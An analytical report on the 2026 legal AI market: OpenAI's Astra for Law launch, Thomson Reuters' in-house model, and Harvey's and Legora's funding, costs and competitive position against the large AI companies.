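Microsoft announced its next changes on 17 November, the same day OpenAI updated Astra for Law. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists suggested tasks, more plugins and reports on the business value of Cowork, none of them specific to legal work. One of its examples of current use is legal teams checking a stack of agreements against a playbook.

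### Thomson Reuters trains its own model

Thomson Reuters sells through all four companies but has also built an alternative to their models, a language model called Thomson. It made Thomson by further training an open-source model on its legal, tax and regulatory content, according to the company's *Meet Thomson*. OpenAI did no such training for Astra for Law.

*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes an internal project that drew on Thomson Reuters' archives and its thousands of subject experts. Kardos-Nyheim founded Safe Sign Technologies, which Thomson Reuters bought. The experts may be as valuable as the archives, because it takes people who know the field to judge whether a model's answer is correct.

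The first use is Tabular Analysis, a CoCounsel feature that reviews many documents and puts the answers in a table. Thomson Reuters (2026) chose it because the work is structured and has a clear standard of accuracy. Cost was probably a reason too. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, reading 1,000 contracts of 16,000 tokens each costs $160. If a lawyer asks 12 questions about each contract and the software sends the whole contract with every question, the cost rises to $1,920. Thomson Reuters says its model is much cheaper to run than comparable ones.

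In the company's own tests, Thomson beat GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Thomson Reuters unveils in-house AI model for lawyers* (Mitchell, 2026). Newer models have since overtaken some of these models on legal research. One of the tests extracted each claim from a research report and checked whether the cited source supported it. This check would catch a real case cited for the wrong point, but not a controlling case that the report left out.

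Newer general models overtook Harvey's custom model, and the same could happen to Thomson Reuters' model. Thomson Reuters could repeat its training on a newer open-source model each time, but it would have to pay for that work and test the result again. It has a safer fallback than Harvey had at first, because CoCounsel still uses outside models. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reported that administrators can replace Thomson with another model even in Tabular Analysis.

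The rest of CoCounsel still depends partly on the companies Thomson Reuters competes with. Anthropic said Thomson Reuters had rebuilt the product with Claude's kit for making agents. A new version of CoCounsel Legal, which became generally available on 20 August, four days before Thomson, has a tool that takes litigators from research to a first draft of a brief. Thomson Reuters (2026) stressed CoCounsel's grounding in Westlaw and Practical Law, which customers get whichever model generates the text. The company planned to put Thomson into more of its legal and tax products over the following year, but as of early December it was unclear whether lawyers could use it outside Tabular Analysis.

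## What happened to legal AI companies after the launch

The legal AI start-ups Harvey and Legora were both growing fast when OpenAI launched Astra for Law, and Legora raised another $550 million five weeks later. As of early December 2026, the published figures show no clear effect of the launch on either company or on the big legal publishers. An effect can't be ruled out, because most of the figures cover the months before the launch and OpenAI at first admitted only selected US firms.

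### Buying from OpenAI and competing with it

Harvey and Legora pay OpenAI to use GPT-6 Astra, which partly powers the products they sell to lawyers. They also have plugins in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has named both as future API customers for Astra for Law. But OpenAI also competes with them, because a law firm with access to Astra for Law can now ask ChatGPT many of the questions it would have asked Harvey or Legora.

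As a supplier to legal AI companies, OpenAI also decides when they get its newest tools. A start-up that wanted to use OpenAI's index in its own product had to wait for the API version, while OpenAI was already offering the index to law firms.

OpenAI has some reason to treat Harvey well, since its start-up fund was Harvey's first investor. If a firm drops Harvey for ChatGPT, OpenAI gains a subscription but loses API fees, and its stake in Harvey may lose value. The current size of that stake is unclear. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) does not include the fund in its list of investors, but the fund could still hold its earlier shares.

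Microsoft has a similar relationship with Harvey. Its legal department is a Harvey customer, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation and acquires Guardrails* (Stanciuc, 2026), but Microsoft now sells legal skills of its own. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported that Harvey has worked inside Microsoft 365 Copilot since June and that both start-ups were plugin partners for the October launch.

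Law firms also deal with several of these companies at once. Latham & Watkins is a Harvey customer and advises OpenAI on ethical walls. Legora's *$550M Series D* (2026), published in March, lists Cleary Gottlieb among the company's customer wins and partnerships, and in August the firm became a launch customer for Google's legal product. A firm that signs up for Astra for Law may therefore keep using a start-up's product too, though it might buy fewer subscriptions to it.

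### What Harvey adds to GPT-6 Astra

Six days after the launch, OpenAI published a customer story, *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is about the general model, which Harvey buys through the API, and doesn't mention Astra for Law.

Harvey first collects the material relevant to a task, such as court information, the firm's own documents and case-law research. It then gives this to GPT-6 Astra, which analyses it and writes a draft. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra said the company could now give the model more context and get better-structured documents back. Harvey also said the formatting was substantially better than other models', but gave no figures.

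Harvey also has a "memory panel", which stores a lawyer's preferences, such as numbered lists, colour-coded issues, and priority for EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database of company filings. When the lawyer asks for a memo on a company's debts, the panel shows these preferences beside the sources and the draft. The lawyer can see why the memo relied on the annual report rather than a news story, and can change the setting if the company is private and files nothing on EDGAR.

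This saves her from repeating the same instructions, but OpenAI could build something similar fairly easily. Harvey's connections to each firm's files and its knowledge of how the firm's lawyers work would be harder to copy, though OpenAI's engineers have begun similar work at three large firms.

### Using several suppliers' models

Harvey has used Claude as well as OpenAI's models since at least 2025, and it now has its own legal model, Tenet. Stanciuc reports that Harvey built Tenet by fine-tuning Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so other companies can download it and run it themselves. Harvey is hiring engineers to work on more models, even though newer general models overtook the custom model it trained with OpenAI.

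Harvey also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. If Harvey spends $100 a month on one expensive model for a lawyer, moving 90% of that work, such as pulling dates out of leases, to a model that costs a tenth as much would cut the bill to $19. The saving depends on recognising which tasks are easy. A lease that looks routine may have an amendment that changes the date, and a cheaper model may miss it.

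Legora also uses a mixture of models, including Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Legora raises $550M to fuel U.S. expansion of AI agents* (2026). Neither company has said what share of its work goes to OpenAI. If OpenAI raised its prices or kept its best legal features for ChatGPT, both could move some of that work to other providers' models. Switching would be harder if OpenAI's model were clearly the best for law, but GPT-6 Astra ranked 36th in Vals AI's research test.

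### Will specialists last?

Some observers expect the large AI companies to absorb most of the legal AI market. The underlying model does most of the reading and writing, and many firms already pay for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, so a second subscription has to justify its cost. Logue (2026) makes a similar argument about the publishers in *RELX, Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer H1 2026*, warning that tools from the big technology companies cost a fraction of the publishers' own, are only slightly worse, and keep improving.

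According to Artificial Lawyer, a model is of limited use on its own until it reaches a certain level of dependability, above which it becomes immensely powerful. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test of professional tasks from start to finish, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only some of those tasks are legal. At that level, lawyers still need software that organises the work and helps them check it, which is a large part of what the specialists sell. A much more dependable model would make some of that software unnecessary.

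Others expect specialists to last because they offer more than a model. Thomson Reuters owns commentary and a citator that OpenAI lacks. Start-ups have less content, but they can offer support, workflows made for lawyers, and a choice of models. In a letter to Fortune, Legora's chief executive wrote that the company now employs more lawyers than software engineers (Junestrand (2026), in *We just raised another $550 million to bring AI to the legal*). When a model maker improves its model, its start-up customers usually get the improvement too.

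In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra answered many more research questions correctly once OpenAI added an index and legal instructions, so the software around a model matters. But OpenAI built those additions itself, within months of hiring Jason Boehmig to lead its legal products. Specialist companies that own something a model maker can't build quickly, such as decades of edited commentary, are probably much safer than start-ups whose main product is a set of good instructions.

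### Artificial Lawyer's three scenarios

On 2 June, the day after Boehmig announced his move, Artificial Lawyer set out three ways the market might develop. The article covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, which had not yet launched its legal product.

**Big Tech eats legal tech.** The AI companies pursue legal work seriously because they want growth to support their share prices after going public. They hire people from legal software companies and law firms, send engineers to customers, and build up support. Company legal departments switch first because they have few close ties to legal software vendors. Makers of contract software then sell their businesses or collapse. Large law firms change less because they like having a choice of suppliers, and companies with large data collections or document systems are fairly safe.

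OpenAI and Anthropic release decent legal tools but don't build the teams to support them. Customers have to adapt the tools themselves. Some enjoy this, but many others prefer to buy a finished product. Specialist legal AI companies lose some business and find selling harder, because every buyer now knows what OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

The AI companies lose interest because legal work earns less than they hoped. They keep the products running but stop improving them, and the staff gradually leave.

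The third scenario had not happened by December. OpenAI updated Astra for Law after two months and let more customers request it, and Google entered the market. Artificial Lawyer had said Microsoft might drop out, and reported in June that users didn't find Microsoft's Legal Agent good enough to make a real impact. Microsoft instead released it worldwide in October. Still, six months is a short time, and companies often give up on a product only after a few years of poor sales.

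Events so far fall between the first two scenarios. OpenAI hired a well-known founder and sent engineers to law firms, as in the first. But it has named only three firms with custom tools, and most other customers have to adapt the product themselves. Legora has more than 1,000 employees in 18 offices, but the size of OpenAI's legal team is unclear, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI could support thousands of firms in the same way. Anthropic went public only in November, so any pressure from shareholders to win more legal work has had little time to build.

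The evidence so far doesn't fit the first scenario's main prediction, that legal departments would leave the specialists. Legal departments made up over 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter, according to *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides at $8.8B* (Stanciuc, 2026). But that quarter ended 13 days after the launch, and the figure doesn't account for customers who left.

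### Harvey's and Legora's funding

Harvey announced its latest funding on 9 September, eight days before the launch, and Legora on 21 October. The table compares them. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions at a given moment.

| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valuation in March 2026 | $11 billion | $5.55 billion |
| Valuation reportedly sought in August | $15.5 billion | Over $10 billion |
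| Valuation in the latest round | $15.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Amount raised in the latest round | $550 million | $550 million |
| Annual recurring revenue | Over $400 million | Over $200 million |
| Valuation divided by revenue | About 39 | About 44 |
| Customers | Over 3,000 | Over 2,400 |

Harvey puts its valuation at $15.5 billion, though some reports give $15.6 billion. It was already discussing that price on 7 August, according to *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Google announced its legal product before Harvey closed the deal, and the valuation didn't fall. Investors also knew by then that OpenAI was planning a legal product, so the price may already have allowed for some competition from it.

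Legora's round is better evidence because it came after the launch. Investors valued Legora 59% higher than in March. They also paid slightly more per dollar of revenue than Harvey's investors had, though both revenue figures are minimums and Legora was growing faster. Five new investors joined, including Fidelity and J.P. Morgan, so they evidently didn't expect OpenAI to take all of Legora's customers soon.

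However, Legora was reportedly seeking a valuation of over $10 billion in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*), and it got at least 12% less. OpenAI's launch could have lowered the valuation, but so could Google's or Microsoft's. The higher figure may also have been an opening bid, or wrong. It is unclear when Legora and its investors agreed on the final valuation, and none of the reports attributes the difference to OpenAI.

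Legora's revenue is even weaker evidence of the launch's effect. The company's recurring revenue grew from $100 million to $200 million in less than six months, and at most five weeks of that period came after 17 September. Law firms often buy software on contracts of a year or more, so a firm that decided in October to replace Legora with ChatGPT might still be paying for Legora the following summer.

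Most of Legora's customers may not have been able to switch to Astra for Law. They are spread over more than 80 markets, while Astra covers US law and was available only in the United States at launch. The risk to Legora is greater among the top US law firms, because more than half of the 50 highest-earning ones are its customers. The US is now its largest source of revenue.

Junestrand wrote that Legora's daily active users spend more than two hours a day on it. This figure covers only the people who open Legora on a given day. If 10,000 of its 140,000 users did so, the claim could be true even though the other 130,000 spent no time on it that day.

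### What Legora earns from each lawyer

It is unclear whether Harvey or Legora changed its prices after the launch. Legora's published figures of $200 million in yearly revenue and 140,000 users imply an average of roughly $1,400 per user a year, or $120 a month, though large firms probably pay quite different prices from small ones.

At that average revenue per user, Legora has to watch its costs. GPT-6 Astra cost $10.58 per hard research question in Vals AI's test, so 12 of them a month would cost more than the average user brings in. Ordinary tasks are much cheaper, and a big customer like Legora may get a discount. Even so, these costs help explain why Harvey sends simple work to cheaper models, and why both companies would worry if OpenAI included Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise at little extra cost.

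Legal AI companies could reduce the risk by selling to people other than lawyers. Artificial Lawyer reported that Legora is extending its platform to audit, tax, compliance and risk. This would give Legora new customers, but it would also have to compete with the AI companies in those markets.

### Smaller companies

Much less is known about smaller companies, which may be more vulnerable. In June, three months before Astra for Law launched, an unnamed industry insider told Artificial Lawyer, "Nearly everyone is looking to sell at the moment." The site had seen lists of legal software companies for sale, including well-known names, and said that many couldn't find a buyer. The launch can't have caused this, but OpenAI's known plans and Anthropic's product may have contributed.

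It is unclear how many of those companies have since sold, merged or closed. Harvey bought Guardrails AI, a start-up that makes security software for AI agents, in the same week as its September funding. Guardrails AI did not make legal software, so the purchase is weak evidence of distress among companies that do.

The lack of news from small companies probably makes the legal AI market look healthier than it is. Harvey and Legora announce their revenue because it is growing, while a contract software company that has lost a third of its customers will probably keep quiet for as long as it can.

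### The publishers' shares

After Anthropic announced Claude for Legal in May, RELX shares fell as much as 2.7% and Wolters Kluwer shares as much as 2.1%, while the wider market rose, according to Stockopedia's *European data, IT stocks lag as Anthropic move, AI concerns weigh*. Both had fallen much further in February.

It is unclear how Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer shares moved relative to the market on 17 and 18 September. Reuters mentioned no share falls in its launch-day report, but that report was about the product. A fall of 2% or 3% wouldn't be strong evidence that the launch had hurt a company's shares, because they can move that much on other days. Wolters Kluwer rose 6.8% on 14 September, three days before the launch, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Wolters Kluwer Aktie legt am 14.09.2026 stark zu* (2026).

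Share prices also react to a launch only to the extent that it surprises investors. OpenAI had confirmed its legal plans in June, and Anthropic and Google had already released similar products. Investors might have decided months earlier that OpenAI would hurt the publishers, in which case share prices would already have reflected that by 17 September.

The publishers' shares rose on some later mornings. Wolters Kluwer opened nearly 3% higher on 19 October, the second trading day after Microsoft's launch, according to Drimble's *Beursupdate* (2026), a Dutch market report. Drimble also listed RELX and Wolters Kluwer among the biggest risers in Amsterdam on the morning of 4 December. These single-day moves don't show whether the shares were higher or lower than before the launch.

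The publishers' businesses were doing better than their shares before the launch. RELX's legal unit grew 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 7% for the whole company, according to a news report on Euronext. Logue found that all three publishers had grown faster than a year earlier, and wrote in August that investors were "pricing a collapse that is not happening". The publishers' second-half results will be more useful for judging the launch, although subscriptions will delay any effect on those results too.

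Wolters Kluwer also works with OpenAI, and they expanded their collaboration on 3 June, according to a company announcement listed on Euronext (2026). Like Harvey, Wolters Kluwer could benefit from OpenAI's models and still lose customers to OpenAI's products.

### Separating this launch from the others

Thomson Reuters' model, Google's legal product and GPT-6 Astra all came out in the month before the launch, and Microsoft's legal skills followed a month after it. A firm that cancelled a specialist product in November might have done so because of Astra for Law, because Copilot now had legal skills in Word, or because the general version of ChatGPT had become good enough. A fall in Harvey's sales would not show which of these was responsible.

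OpenAI's launch gave selected firms a new research tool and made OpenAI a competitor to Harvey and Legora as well as their supplier. There is no good evidence yet that either company lost a customer as a result, or that the launch changed their prices or valuations.

The best test would be to compare the Harvey and Legora renewal rates of firms that got Astra for Law in September with those of similar firms that didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI chose the first firms, and some of them were its own lawyers. Firms that had to wait until after 17 November would make a better comparison group, if OpenAI admitted them gradually and for reasons unrelated to their other software. Harvey and Legora have the renewal figures but little reason to publish bad ones.
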